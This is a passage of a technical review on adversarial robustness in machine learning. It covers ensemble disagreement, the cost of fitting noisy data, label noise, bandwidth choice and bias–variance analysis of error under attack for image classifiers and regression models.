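- **Ensemble agreement:** how similar the outputs were across many models of different sizes, trained on different subsets of the data.

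On the three smaller datasets, attack distance correlated very strongly with change after further training. On ImageNet, it correlated most strongly with ensemble agreement and with the models' average confidence. Carlini and colleagues explain that an attack moves the image towards the boundary and further training moves the boundary, so both indicate how far the image is from the boundary. This explanation closely matches the margin model.

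Neither comparison isolates the effect of a new seed. The models in the ensemble differed in size and training data, and small models may fail on an image that every large model gets right. The other comparison continues training a finished model. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found in *The Butterfly Effect* that a tiny change early in training reliably makes otherwise identical runs diverge, but that the effect shrinks quickly the later the change is made. A model that receives further training will therefore probably stay closer to the original than one trained from scratch. Carlini and colleagues considered training the second model from scratch but rejected the idea because the randomness of training made the rankings unstable. Averaging over many retrained models would reduce that problem but take much more compute.

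They also found a clear exception in the MNIST digit 1, which models classified with very high confidence even though small perturbations were enough to change its class. In the margin model, these digits seem to have both a large m and a large g.

In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) provide indirect evidence through a third quantity they call prediction depth. At each layer of a network, they classified an image by a vote among the 30 training images with the most similar internal representations. An image's prediction depth is the earliest layer from which the vote always matches the network's final answer. It is low for clear, typical images and high for confusing or mislabelled ones.

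In one study, researchers trained 250 networks, each on a random 90% of the data, and recorded for each image how many of the networks not trained on it agreed with their majority prediction. Agreement was high for images with a low prediction depth, and the lower bound on agreement fell roughly linearly as depth increased. Depth measured in a single network also predicted how much 24 other networks agreed. Images with a low depth also needed larger adversarial perturbations. Images on which networks agree are therefore probably harder to attack on average, although agreement and perturbation size could each be correlated with depth without being closely correlated with each other.

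Errors also link disagreement to vulnerability indirectly. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that misclassified images lie much closer to the decision boundary than correctly classified ones. Networks make disproportionately many errors on images they disagree about, since at least one of any two conflicting answers must be wrong. This again suggests a correlation between disagreement and ease of attack, although some images are misclassified by every network.

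Such a correlation is useful only if attack distance depends on the image and not just on the seed. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) provides some evidence that it does. For MNIST networks trained with five seeds, the adversarial perturbation's length varied less across seeds for a given image than across images for a given seed.

None of these studies tests this directly by retraining one procedure many times with only the seed changed, counting how often each image's predicted class changes, and correlating those counts with attack distance. The available evidence supports a correlation in the expected direction, but doesn't show how strong it is under ordinary retraining.

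### Disagreement as a warning sign

For ordinary inputs, disagreement between retrained models is a useful warning of error. Jordan relies on class-wise calibration, which holds approximately for neural networks. For example, if 30–40% of retrained networks classify each of a group of images as a cat, about 30–40% of those images really are cats, so any one network has a real chance of being wrong about them.

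*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) uses this idea to decide which predictions a human expert should check. Its score combines the margin of an ensemble's averaged prediction with how much each model's prediction varies under small changes to the input's internal representation. In tests on language models, including models fine-tuned to classify tabular data, checking with an ensemble let far fewer wrong predictions through than checking with a single model, and sent only moderately more cases to the expert.

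The method can't catch errors that all the models share, as Banerjee and colleagues point out, and such errors are common. D'Amour and colleagues' ImageNet networks were each wrong on about 24% of the test images. On average, two networks disagreed on only 16% of the images, so they gave the same wrong answer on at least 8%.

Attacks create a further problem because calibration is an average over ordinary inputs, and an attacker chooses unusual ones. Whether disagreement reveals an attack depends mainly on how well the attack transfers to the retrained models. Suppose an attacker lowers the deployed model's score by 0.8 on the input with a margin of 0.5. If the perturbation has no effect on the retrained models, about 98% of them will still give the correct answer and disagree with the deployed model, making the attack obvious. If it lowers every model's score by the same amount, only about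 12% will disagree.

For the input with a margin of 0.1, a perturbation that transfers fully makes the models agree more. Before the attack, 34% of the models disagree with the majority. Afterwards, the average score is −0.7 and only 0.3% still give the correct answer. A detector that relies on disagreement would therefore be more likely to flag the original input than the attacked one. If the attacker stopped as soon as the answer changed, the average score would be near zero and the models would be evenly split, so testing a detector only on the smallest successful perturbations will overstate how well it works.

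D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simplified network with one hidden layer, in which the first layer's weights are random and only the second layer is trained. They then chose a small shift to apply to every test input, designed to harm the model trained from one particular random seed. The shift roughly tripled that model's error but barely affected models with other random weights, so comparing a few retrained copies would easily expose such an attack.

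*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) found conditions that make an adversarial input for one model more likely to fool others. It measured the distance from each input to the decision boundaries of different models along several directions. The boundaries were closer to each other than to the input. In one case, a linear classifier's boundary was about 4 units from the input, and the other models' boundaries were within 1 unit of the linear classifier's. A perturbation that crosses one boundary and continues a little further will often cross the others too. These models were of different types, and retrained copies of a single type would probably be at least as similar.

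An attacker who knows about the alarm can search for a perturbation that changes the answers of several models at once. Feinman and colleagues in 2017, and Smith and Gal in 2018, explored detectors that flag inputs on which a network is uncertain. They estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly switching off random parts of the network, which takes less computation than retraining it. But Carlini and Wagner showed in 2017 that attackers who know how a detector works can often design perturbations that evade it.

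## Does fitting noisy training data exactly make a model easier to attack?

Fitting noisy training data exactly makes a model easier to attack when the training points lie so close together that an attacker can often move an input onto one of them. In high dimensions, the points can be far apart, so a model may be able to fit the noise and stay robust, but ordinary training doesn't necessarily find such a model.

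### How a model can fit noise and still predict well

Many large models interpolate their training data, meaning they fit every example exactly, and still predict well on new data. Researchers call this benign overfitting. Statisticians traditionally took interpolation as a sign that a model would predict badly, because a model that fits noisy examples exactly has learned the noise too.

One way that fitting noisy data exactly can make a model easier to attack is by creating narrow spikes. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and a model follows the true function everywhere except at its 100 training points, where it jumps to the noisy answer. If each spike is one millionth wide, the spikes together cover one ten-thousandth of the line, so they hardly affect the average error. But an attacker who can move an input by up to 0.001 in either direction can reach a spike from any input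 within that distance of a training point, which is about 18% of inputs.

Retraining on new data would move all the spikes. But at any given input, nearly all the retrained models would still follow the true function, so the variance over datasets would be tiny. A model can therefore be jagged without having high variance. The positions of its spikes depend on the particular training set, but this barely affects its predictions on ordinary inputs.

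### What interpolation costs under attack

In *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, Peng and Yang (2026) prove that every interpolating method has this weakness, whatever the shape of its spikes. They consider n training inputs spread fairly evenly over a d-dimensional unit cube, with a density between two positive constants. Each answer is the value of a true function plus Gaussian noise ξ with standard deviation σ. The true function has smoothness β. When β is at most 1, this means the function's values at two inputs differ by at most a constant times the distance between the inputs raised to the power β. Larger values of β also require smooth derivatives.

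A model is in the interpolation class with tolerance δ if its output is within δ of the noisy answer at every training point. Exact interpolation is the case δ = 0. The error under attack is an average over inputs. Each input contributes the largest squared difference between its true value and the model's output at any point within r of it.

Peng and Yang had already found the best error that any method can guarantee for all functions of a given smoothness. Leaving out constant factors, it is

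r^(2 min(1, β)) + n^(−2β/(2β + d))

The first term arises because the true function itself changes within the attacker's reach. The second is the ordinary estimation error, which shrinks with more data. For interpolating methods there is a third term, the average over inputs x of

E[ max over training points i within r of x of (|ξᵢ| − δ)₊² ]

where the subscript + means that negative values count as zero. This is the expected largest squared excess of the noise over the tolerance, among the training points that the attacker can reach.

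The proof considers a true function that is zero everywhere. An interpolating model must then output a value of size at least |ξᵢ| − δ at training point i, and the attacker can move the input to the reachable training point with the largest noise. The model's behaviour between the training points cannot prevent this. Peng and Yang also show that no further penalty is necessary, by changing a good smooth estimator only in tiny neighbourhoods of the training points. The resulting model achieves the three-term rate. Without an attack, the third term vanishes, so interpolation does not worsen the ordinary rate.

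One consequence has been called the curse of sample size. If inputs are spread evenly over [0, 1], the model fits the training data exactly and r = 0.001, the attacker's range covers 0.002 of the line. The probability that this range contains at least one training point is 1 − 0.998ⁿ, which grows with n (ignoring inputs very near the ends).

| Training examples n | Probability of a training point within reach | Average largest squared noise within reach, as a multiple of σ² |
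|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18% | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 86% | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 4.9 |

More data gives the attacker more spikes to choose from, although it would help a method that smooths over the noise. In general, for a small fixed tolerance, the extra term is about nr^d when that number is small. Once nr^d passes about 1, the term grows like log(nr^d). Eventually the interpolating model does worse than one that always predicts zero, whose error stays bounded.

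The effect of interpolation depends heavily on the tolerance δ. If δ is larger than a constant times √(log n), interpolation doesn't worsen the rate. But the largest of n Gaussian noise values is also about that size, so a model with this tolerance need not fit much noise. If δ grows more slowly, as a lower power of log n, then the error at radii of n^(−1/d) or more falls more slowly than any fixed power of n.

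Peng and Yang conclude that interpolating neural networks cannot achieve the best possible robustness, whatever their architecture. Their result holds the number of dimensions d fixed while the number of examples n grows, and the error stops shrinking at a radius of about n^(−1/d). For 50,000 examples, that radius is 0.00002 in one dimension but 0.996 in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, which is almost the full range of a pixel value. The theorem therefore can't explain by itself why a change of 8/255 fools an image classifier. It might if images effectively vary in only a few ways, but then they would violate the theorem's assumption that inputs are spread over the whole cube.

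### Experiments with noisy regression

Peng and Yang simulated noisy data with one input between −2 and 2, and compared methods that fit the noise to different degrees. The local polynomial method fits a smooth curve to nearby points. Two variants use the same curve but change its value at the training points alone, which isolates the effect of interpolation. A fourth method gives unlimited weight to a training point as the input approaches it, so it fits every point exactly. The network in the last row has the smallest weights that fit all the data. These are the median squared errors over 100 repetitions, for the true function x³ − x and 80 training examples:

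| Method | No attack | Attack with r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Same curve, within 0.91 of every answer | 0.072 | 0.203 |
| Same curve, within 0.3 of every answer | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Local polynomial with unlimited weights, exact fit | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbour, exact fit | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Neural network, exact fit | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The first three methods have the same error without an attack, but under attack the one that fits the noise most closely has three times the error of the plain curve. The network's figures are much less certain, with standard errors of 0.822 and 2.155. The curse of sample size also appeared in a test with another true function and r = 0.1. Increasing the sample from 80 to 300 reduced the local polynomial's error under attack from 0.191 to 0.121 but raised the error of the exact fit with unlimited weights from 1.233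 to 2.246.

They then trained a network to predict the fuel economy of cars from their weight and horsepower, with both features scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Between 30 and 1,000 passes over the 300 training examples, the median ordinary error rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681, while the error under attacks of up to 0.1 per feature rose from 1.313 to 3.042. The error under attack was lowest after 20 passes, slightly before the ordinary error was. With all the available features, the attack did less additional damage, which fits the theory's dependence on dimension. But this experiment can't separate the effect of fitting noise from other effects of longer training, and the errors after 1,000 passes varied widely between random splits of the data.

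### Stopping before the model fits the noise

If fitting noise causes the damage, stopping training earlier should avoid it. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026) prove this for extremely wide networks in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*. The weights of such networks barely move during training, and their predictions approach those of kernel regression, which combines the training answers based on how similar each training input is to the new one. The network determines the measure of similarity, which is called the neural tangent kernel (NTK).

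The result covers regression with a true function of smoothness s > d/2. (The definition of smoothness uses Sobolev spaces and is somewhat broader than Peng and Yang's.) Training with small gradient steps for a time proportional to n^((d+1)/(2s+d)) achieves the best possible rate under attack, r^(2 min(1, s)) + n^(−2s/(2s+d)). The stopping time doesn't depend on r, and the training uses no adversarial examples. If training continues until the network fits every answer, the error under attack is at least a constant times log(nr^d) once nr^d is large.

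The two results leave a large gap in training time. With d = s = 1 and n = 100, the stopping time is about 22, ignoring constants, but the proof of harm applies only after a time of about n⁷, or 10¹⁴. Experiments show what happens in between. Hou and colleagues computed the idealized predictions over time for simulated data with one and five inputs and for medical data on diabetes. In every case, the error under attack first fell and then rose, sharply with one input but levelling off in the other two cases. They also trained a real network, with 100,000 units in its hidden layer, on ten noisy points. The final network had sharp peaks at those points, while the one they stopped early was smooth.

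Testing a model without attacking it might not reveal the problem. When Hou and colleagues added a very narrow spike to the kernel, the fully fitted model's error without an attack shrank to zero with more data for smooth true functions, but its error under attack still grew. They also tried to repair fully fitted models with a form of randomized smoothing that discards extreme predictions, which worked well on the dataset with one input but poorly on the other two.

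These results concern ordinary training and agree with Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' finding that an image classifier was more robust when training stopped at the lowest test loss. Early stopping also matters in adversarial training, but there the network must fit attacked examples.

### Hiding noise in many features

Linear models can overfit benignly without any visible spikes. In *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, Hao and Zhang (2024) study linear models with more features than examples. Many weight vectors then fit the data exactly, and the usual choice is the shortest. They give conditions under which, as the sample grows, the shortest vector's excess error on ordinary inputs shrinks to zero while its error under a Euclidean attack of fixed size grows without limit.

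For example, suppose a linear model is trained on 1,000 examples. One useful feature has variance 1 and a true weight of 1, and 100,000 irrelevant features have much smaller variances. The answers contain noise with variance 1, which the model fits by putting a tiny weight on every irrelevant feature. The contributions of these features mostly cancel out on a new input, but an attacker can make them add up. For an attack of length 1, the largest squared change in the prediction is the squared length of the weight vector.

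Let T be the total variance of the irrelevant features. The squared length of the weight vector is approximately 1,000/(1,000 + T) + 1,000/T, where the second term comes from the noise.

| Total variance T of the irrelevant features | Excess error on ordinary inputs | Worst squared change for an attack of length 1 | The same change if the answers had no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 101 | 0.99 |
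| 100 | 0.02 | 10.9 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.26 | 1.5 | 0.50 |

In the second row, an attack about a tenth as long as a typical input can change the output by more than 3, although the model's average excess error is only 0.02. The last column illustrates Hao and Zhang's point that without noise, the fitted weight vector is a projection of the true one and can't be longer, so interpolation does no harm.

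The example also shows why accuracy and robustness conflict. A large T keeps the noise weights short, but it also moves weight from the useful feature to the irrelevant ones, half of it in the last row. Hao and Zhang prove that ridge regression, which penalizes long weight vectors, can't avoid this conflict under some further conditions, mainly that the feature variances and the true weights both decline slowly. In that case, either the error under attack grows without limit or the ordinary error shrinks more slowly than it does without the penalty. If a few features carry nearly all the information, a model that uses only those features can be both accurate and robust.

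### Label noise in classification

In classification, noise usually means wrong labels. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong, the inputs are spread evenly over [0, 1] and the classifier fits every label. An attacker who can move an input by up to r = 0.001 can then reach a mislabelled training point from 18% of inputs if there are 1,000 training examples, and from 86% if there are 10,000. These probabilities match those in the regression example with a tenth of the data, because only one point in ten is useful to the attacker.

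In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) proved a general version of this. They assumed that much of the data lies in a limited number of small balls, each with a fair share of the probability and only one true class. With enough training data, every ball contains a mislabelled example, and any classifier that fits it is vulnerable throughout the ball. They also constructed a problem in which one type of classifier can't fit the wrong labels and makes no errors on test inputs, even under attack. Another type fits every training label and can be perfectly accurate on ordinary inputs, but its error under attack is always at least 10%.

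Sanyal and colleagues found in experiments that networks that fitted more label noise were more vulnerable to attack, including on MNIST. They also found wrong labels in the standard versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Networks that used adversarial training, or TRADES, a variant that explicitly balances accuracy against robustness, failed to fit some of these labels. But they also failed to fit some correctly labelled images that were unusual for their class, and Sanyal and colleagues say this partly explains why such networks are less accurate on ordinary images.

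Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, removed the assumptions about balls. Let N be the number of balls of radius r/2 needed to cover all possible inputs, and η the share of wrong labels. If the number of training examples is at least

(8N/η) log(2N/q)

then, with probability at least 1 − q, every classifier that fits all the labels has an adversarial risk of at least 25%. On the line from 0 to 1, with r = 0.01, 10% wrong labels and q = 0.05, N is 100 and the formula requires about 66,000 examples. A direct calculation for evenly spread inputs gives a risk of 86% with only 1,000. The theorem is more demanding because it has to hold for any distribution of the inputs.

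In many dimensions, the theorem requires an enormous N. Paleka and Sanyal estimate that it would need more than 10⁷⁸⁴ examples to explain an effect already visible on MNIST with 50,000. A better proof can't close this gap without further assumptions, because Paleka and Sanyal also construct a case where a classifier fits noisy labels exactly and is still robust. The inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, with 1.01^d training examples (about 19 trillion for d = 3,072). These points are typically so far apart that the classifier can confine each mislabelled one to its own small region, and the share of inputs within an attacker's reach of these regions shrinks to zero as d grows.

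Real networks are more vulnerable than this construction, so how they fit a wrong label must matter. Paleka and Sanyal suggest that the misclassified region may be narrow among realistic inputs but wide just outside them. They illustrate this with data on a line in a plane. A T-shaped region can touch the line at a single mislabelled point and spread out above the line, so a small upward push moves many correctly classified points into the region. As in boundary tilting, the attacker uses directions in which the data hardly vary. The example shows that the mechanism is possible, but not that it explains most of the effect in real networks.

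The type of label noise also matters. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) in which three people had chosen each label by majority vote. About 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels and 40% of the CIFAR-100 labels were wrong. For comparison, they trained networks on labels with the same share of random errors, and tested both groups with PGD attacks. On both datasets, random errors made the networks more vulnerable than human errors did. On CIFAR-10, the network that fitted human errors was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels. People tended to mislabel unusual images, and a wrong label on an image with few similar neighbours exposes few other inputs to attack.

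Fitting noise is only one cause of adversarial vulnerability. Networks trained on the original labels are vulnerable too, and Sanyal and colleagues found that removing wrong labels isn't enough to make a network robust. Many perturbations also transfer between networks trained on sets with no images in common. Such sets contain different labelling errors, so this transfer suggests other causes.

### Do more parameters help?

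Bubeck and Sellke's well-known law of robustness (2023) seems to contradict the idea that interpolation harms robustness. They proved that, under certain conditions on the inputs, a network that fits noisy data must be steep somewhere if it has too few parameters. A network therefore needs many more parameters to interpolate smoothly than just to interpolate. Later papers extended the analysis to more general inputs (Wu and colleagues, 2023) and other loss functions (Das and colleagues, 2025).

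Hao and Zhang present their theorem as a refutation of the conjecture that very large models can overfit and become more robust as a result. The theorem doesn't refute the law that might suggest this conjecture, because under the law many parameters are necessary for a gentle slope but may not be sufficient. In the worked example, the model has 100 times as many weights as training examples but can still be very steep.

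A function can fit noisy data with a gentle slope only if the training points are far enough apart. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, two training points on a line that are 0.001 apart will typically have answers that differ by about 0.56. Any function that fits both must have a slope of over 500 between them, however many parameters the model has. But 50,000 random points in a cube with 3,072 dimensions are all likely to be more than 20 apart, so a function with a slope of about 0.2 can fit even the largest noise values among them. A network needs many parameters to represent such a function, and training still has to find it. Peng and Yang's penalty and the law of robustness are therefore compatible, because the penalty is large for dense data and the law allows smooth interpolation when the points are far apart.

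Hassani and Javanmard (2024) report a different effect, which they call a curse of over-parameterization. They analysed a simple type of two-layer network with adversarial training, assuming Gaussian inputs and noise. Error on ordinary inputs is lowest when the network has more parameters than the data require. As attacks become stronger, such large networks no longer have the lowest error under attack. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* found a similar pattern in linear models. Peng and Yang point out that these adversarially trained models don't interpolate, so fitting the noise exactly can't explain the effect.

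Chen and colleagues showed in 2023, however, that adversarially robust linear classifiers can overfit benignly when the noise is low. This is consistent with Hao and Zhang's theorem, which applies only when the noise exceeds a certain level. Together, these results suggest that the number of parameters is a poor guide to robustness unless we also know how much noise there is, how closely the model fits it and how far apart the training points are.

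### How much smoothing does robustness need?

If fitting every training example makes a model easier to attack, the obvious remedy is to average over several examples. A nearest-neighbour classifier does this by taking a majority vote among the labels of the k training examples closest to an input. With k = 1, it fits every wrong label. With k = 21 and 10% of labels wrong at random, the wrong labels win the vote with a probability of less than two in a million, provided all 21 neighbours truly belong to the same class. In 2018, Wang and colleagues analysed how the robustness of these classifiers depends on k and designed a modified one-neighbour rule with a guarantee of robustness for large samples.

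Averaging over more neighbours also removes real detail. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, work out how much detail a robust classifier should give up. They first split its error into two parts. The ordinary excess risk, E₀, is how much more often the classifier errs than the best possible one. The boundary probability, B, is the probability that an input lies within r of a point to which the classifier gives a different answer. The excess risk under attack, Eᵣ, also measured against the best possible ordinary classifier, then satisfies

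½(E₀ + B) ≤ Eᵣ ≤ E₀ + B

This holds for any classifier and any data distribution. For example, if E₀ is 2% and B is 10%, the excess risk under attack is between 6% and 12%. This is because an attack changes nothing where the classifier gives only one answer within the attacker's reach. Where it gives both answers, the attacker can always cause an error, while the best possible classifier would err at most half the time. The formula also explains why label noise can do so much damage, since a tiny region around a mislabelled point adds almost nothing to E₀ but adds everything within r of it to B.

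Zhang and colleagues then determine the best bandwidth, which is the width of the neighbourhood over which a classifier fits the data. They assume that the inputs are spread fairly evenly over a cube, and that the probability of one class has smoothness β. A further assumption, the margin condition, limits how often this probability is close to one half, where the two classes are equally likely. The share of inputs for which it is within t of one half must be at most a constant times t^α. (They also require αβ ≤ d and α min(1, β) ≤ 1.) If the smoothness is the same in every direction, the best bandwidth, up to constants, is the larger of

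n^(−1/(2β+d)) and r^(1/(β+1))

With β = d = 1, n = 1,000 and r = 0.04, the first quantity is 0.1 and the second is 0.2. The bandwidth should therefore be about 0.1 for ordinary accuracy and about 0.2 for robust classification. In robust regression, the second quantity is r itself. Since 0.04 is less than 0.1, the bandwidth can stay at about 0.1.

The figure of 0.2 comes from comparing the loss from ignoring a feature with the loss from following it. Suppose that over a stretch of width h, the probability of the class rises above one half by about h, as a smoothness of 1 allows. A classifier that ignores this stretch chooses the wrong class throughout it, which adds a loss of about h per input, or h² in total. A classifier that follows it creates a new boundary, which exposes inputs within r on either side to attack and adds a loss of about r. The two losses are equal when h = √r = 0.2, so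 a robust classifier should ignore narrower features. In regression, following a bump of the same slope lets an attacker change the output by only about r. This adds a loss of about r², or 0.0016, so there is little reason to remove the bump.

The wider bandwidth is needed only when αβ is less than 1, which means the class probability stays close to one half for many inputs. A narrow bandwidth then creates many boundaries that add little accuracy. If β = 1 and the probability crosses one half at a steady slope, α is 1 and the bandwidth that is best for ordinary accuracy also gives the best rate under attack.

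When the two bandwidths differ, no classifier can achieve both the best ordinary rate and the best rate under attack over a certain range of attack radii, but the loss may be small. In an example by Zhang and colleagues with β = d = 1, α = 1/2 and r = 1/√n, achieving the best ordinary rate multiplies the excess risk under attack by about n^(1/24). Ignoring constants, this factor is 1.3 for 1,000 examples and 1.8 for a million.

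Simulations with 400 examples compared choosing the bandwidth by ordinary validation error with choosing it by validation error under attack. At larger attack radii, the second choice made the boundary probability much lower and the ordinary error only slightly higher. The method that chooses its bandwidth by error under attack was also used to classify 569 breast tumours as benign or malignant from three measurements. Its test error, averaged over attack radii from 0 to 0.08, was 6.4%, compared with 6.8% for a network trained on PGD attacks, 7.0% for one trained with TRADES and 9.6% for the modified one-neighbour rule of Wang and colleagues. The lead over the networks is small. With only three measurements per tumour, a neighbourhood also contains enough examples to average over, which usually wouldn't be true for images with thousands of pixels.

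## What does bias–variance analysis show about error under attack?

In the image classifiers that researchers have measured, bias accounts for most of the error under attack. Models trained on different data tend to fail on the same attacked inputs, so their predictions can be similar and still badly wrong. Low variance across retrained models is therefore not evidence that the training procedure produces robust models.

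### Splitting the error under attack

Yu and colleagues extended the bias–variance decomposition to attacked inputs by letting the attacker respond to each retrained model separately. Let f_T be the model trained on a dataset T, and let δ_T be the perturbation within the radius that most increases the squared error of f_T at an input x. The average attacked output over training sets is

ā = E_T[f_T(x + δ_T)]

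and the two terms are

adversarial bias = E over (x, y) of ‖y − ā‖²

adversarial variance = E over (x, y) of E_T[‖f_T(x + δ_T) − ā‖²]

The outputs are lists of class probabilities, and y has a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other. The two terms add up exactly to the adversarial risk, averaged over training sets. (Any label noise counts as bias in this version.)

The three models in the earlier worked example output 0.9, 0.8 and 1.0 when the true answer was 1. Suppose attacking each model lowers its output by 0.7, to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3. The average is now 0.2, so the adversarial bias is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. The adversarial variance is still about 0.0067, because the outputs are as far apart as before. If an output above 0.5 counts as a "yes", all three models now give the wrong answer. The squared error rises from 0.017 to 0.647, entirely because of the increase in bias.

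Variance rises when an attack works on only some of the models. Suppose it changes the output from 1 to 0 in a share p of them and leaves the rest unchanged. The squared bias is then p² and the variance is p(1 − p). The variance is 0.09 whether the attack works on 10% of the models or 90%, so you can't tell from the variance alone whether a training procedure is fairly robust or very vulnerable.

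With more than two classes, the models can also all be wrong in different ways. If the correct answer is "cat" and one model is certain of "dog" while another is certain of "frog", the bias is 1.5 and the variance is 0.5. If both are certain of "dog", the bias is 2 and the variance is 0.

Yu and colleagues estimate the two terms on CIFAR-10 as follows:

1. Split the 50,000 training images at random into two halves.
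2. Run adversarial training separately on each half.
3. Attack each network separately on every test image, using 20 steps of PGD, each 0.15 times the radius long.
4. For each image, take half the squared distance between the two attacked outputs as the variance.
5. Average this over the test images and over any repeated splits, then subtract it from the average squared error under attack to get the bias.

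For example, if two networks output 0.2 and 0.3 under attack and the true answer is 1, the variance estimate is 0.1²/2 = 0.005. The average squared error is 0.565, so subtracting the variance gives an estimated squared bias of 0.56.

Each network is trained on only 25,000 images, so the method measures the results of training on half the usual data. In the earlier least-squares example, halving the sample from 1,000 to 500 more than doubles the variance, from 0.11 to 0.25.

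The method also uses very few networks. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* used the same approach on clean images, with six networks per setting, and checked its precision by computing the estimates on two separate parts of the data. The two bias estimates differed by 0.6% and the two variance estimates by 3%, on average over network widths. But robustness may be harder to estimate, because it can differ widely between networks, as it did for the MNIST classifiers, and averaging over more images can't remove such differences. PGD can also miss a successful perturbation on one network and find it on the other, and the failed search is then counted as variance.

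### Separate directions for bias and variance

Aboutalebi, Shafiee and colleagues (2020), in *Vulnerability Under Adversarial Machine Learning*, took a different approach. They asked how a small perturbation β changes the bias and variance that a model already has. Let f be the true function, f̂ the output of one trained model and f̄ the average output over retraining. Approximating each function near x by its gradient, they obtained

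error under attack ≈ E[(f − f̄ − ∇f̄·β)²] + Var[f̂] + E[2(f̂ − f̄)(∇f̂ − ∇f̄)·β] + noise

where all functions take their values at the original input x. The perturbation changes the bias through the gradient of the average model, and the variance through the differences between each model's gradient and that average. According to Aboutalebi and colleagues, bias therefore rises fastest in the direction −∇f̄, and variance in the direction (f̂ − f̄)(∇f̂ − ∇f̄). An attack on variance pushes each model further from the average in whichever direction it already deviates. (The direction given for bias is right when the average prediction is too low. When it is too high, the sign has to be reversed.)

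They tested this on a small network that predicts one number from two inputs, retrained with five seeds. Perturbing the inputs along −∇f̄ increased the bias most, while perturbing them along the other direction changed the variance with little effect on the bias. They suggest attacks along this other direction could be hard to detect because the average prediction would hardly change.

However, one step in the proof holds only if every retrained model receives the same perturbation β. The step sets the average of f̄(x + β) − f̂(x + β) over training sets to zero, which follows from the definition of f̄ when β is fixed but is generally false when the attacker chooses β separately for each model.

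Suppose the true answer is 1 everywhere, and retraining produces the models 0.8 + x and 0.8 − x equally often. Their average is 0.8 everywhere. At x = 0, an attacker with a radius of 0.5 moves the input to −0.5 for the first model and to 0.5 for the second, so both output 0.3 and the squared error is 0.49. Even before the gradient approximation, the formula of Aboutalebi and colleagues gives a bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.25, which add up to only 0.29. The missing 0.20 is the cross term, which they set to zero in their proof. Under the definition that Yu and colleagues use, the bias is 0.49 and the variance is zero, because both models make the same error under attack.

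The gradient approximation also leaves out the square of (∇f̂ − ∇f̄)·β, which in this example is the entire variance of 0.25. In linear models, variance over retraining adds to input sensitivity through this same term. The approximation therefore works best for very small perturbations that are the same for every model, such as one computed from the average model. The direction that raises variance fastest doesn't meet this condition because it depends on the individual model.

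Aboutalebi and colleagues also trained four image networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with five seeds each, with and without adversarial training. They compared attacks that changed the images by the same mean squared amount. As the perturbations grew, accuracy fell, and its variance over seeds first rose and then fell, because accuracies that are all close to zero cannot differ much. The variance of the loss kept rising in almost all cases, but remained small compared with the increase in the average loss. Adversarial training made accuracy fall more slowly and reduced its variance.

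The variance of accuracy rises and falls in a way that resembles the p(1 − p) pattern, but it is a different quantity from adversarial variance. If two networks each fail on a different half of the test images, they have the same accuracy, so the variance of accuracy is zero. But they disagree about every image, so the adversarial variance is large. These experiments also changed only the seed, whereas Yu and colleagues changed the training data.

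### Clean images after adversarial training

The main experiments by Yu and colleagues concern clean images. Adversarially trained networks can fit almost all their attacked training images and still make many more errors on clean test images than ordinary networks do. Adversarial training might cause these extra errors by acting as regularization, which should raise bias and lower variance, or by making the decision boundary more jagged, which should raise variance.

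To find out, they trained networks at a range of maximum-norm radii:

| Dataset | Network | Training radii |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 0 to 20/255 |
| CIFAR-100 | PreActResNet-18 | 0 to 16/255 |
| ImageNet10 (ten ImageNet classes) | ResNet-18 | 0 to 16/255 |

Training lasted 200 passes over the data, and each training step used a ten-step PGD attack. On all three datasets, the bias on clean images rose steadily with the training radius and made up most of the error. The variance rose to a peak near the robust interpolation threshold and then fell.

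The pattern also appeared with Euclidean attacks on both CIFAR datasets, and with a version of the decomposition for cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. It also held when training stopped after 100 passes, although the threshold and the peak came at smaller radii. All these datasets are small by current standards, and the results date from 2021.

Neither explanation fits the whole curve. Variance rises below the threshold, probably because the network can still fit every attacked image but must adapt more closely to its particular training set as the radius grows. It falls above the threshold, probably because the network can no longer fit some images, so individual images have less influence. Yu and colleagues describe a larger radius as stronger regularization that lowers the model's effective complexity. They found the large bias surprising, since models that fit their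 training data usually have low bias and high variance. They suggest that adversarial training favours certain solutions even among those that fit all the data.

Logistic regression, a linear method that outputs a probability, shows why variance must eventually fall. Let the label y be +1 or −1 and θ the weight vector. Under a Euclidean attack of radius ε, the worst loss on an example is exactly

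log(1 + exp(−y θ·x + ε‖θ‖))

so the attack acts as a penalty on the length of the weight vector. Let m be the average of y·x over the training set. A short calculation shows that zero weights minimize the total loss whenever ‖m‖ is at most ε.

One of Yu and colleagues' simulations uses 100 examples with 100 inputs each. Each class centre is at a distance of 1 from the origin, and each input has noise with a standard deviation of 0.7, so the length of m is about √(1 + 0.49) = 1.22. At a radius above about 1.4, practically every retraining returns zero weights and a probability of 50% for every input, so the variance is zero even though the models are useless. At smaller radii, the simulated variance rose and peaked near the robust interpolation threshold, as it did in the image networks. The bias fell slightly before it rose.

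### The variance peak over network width

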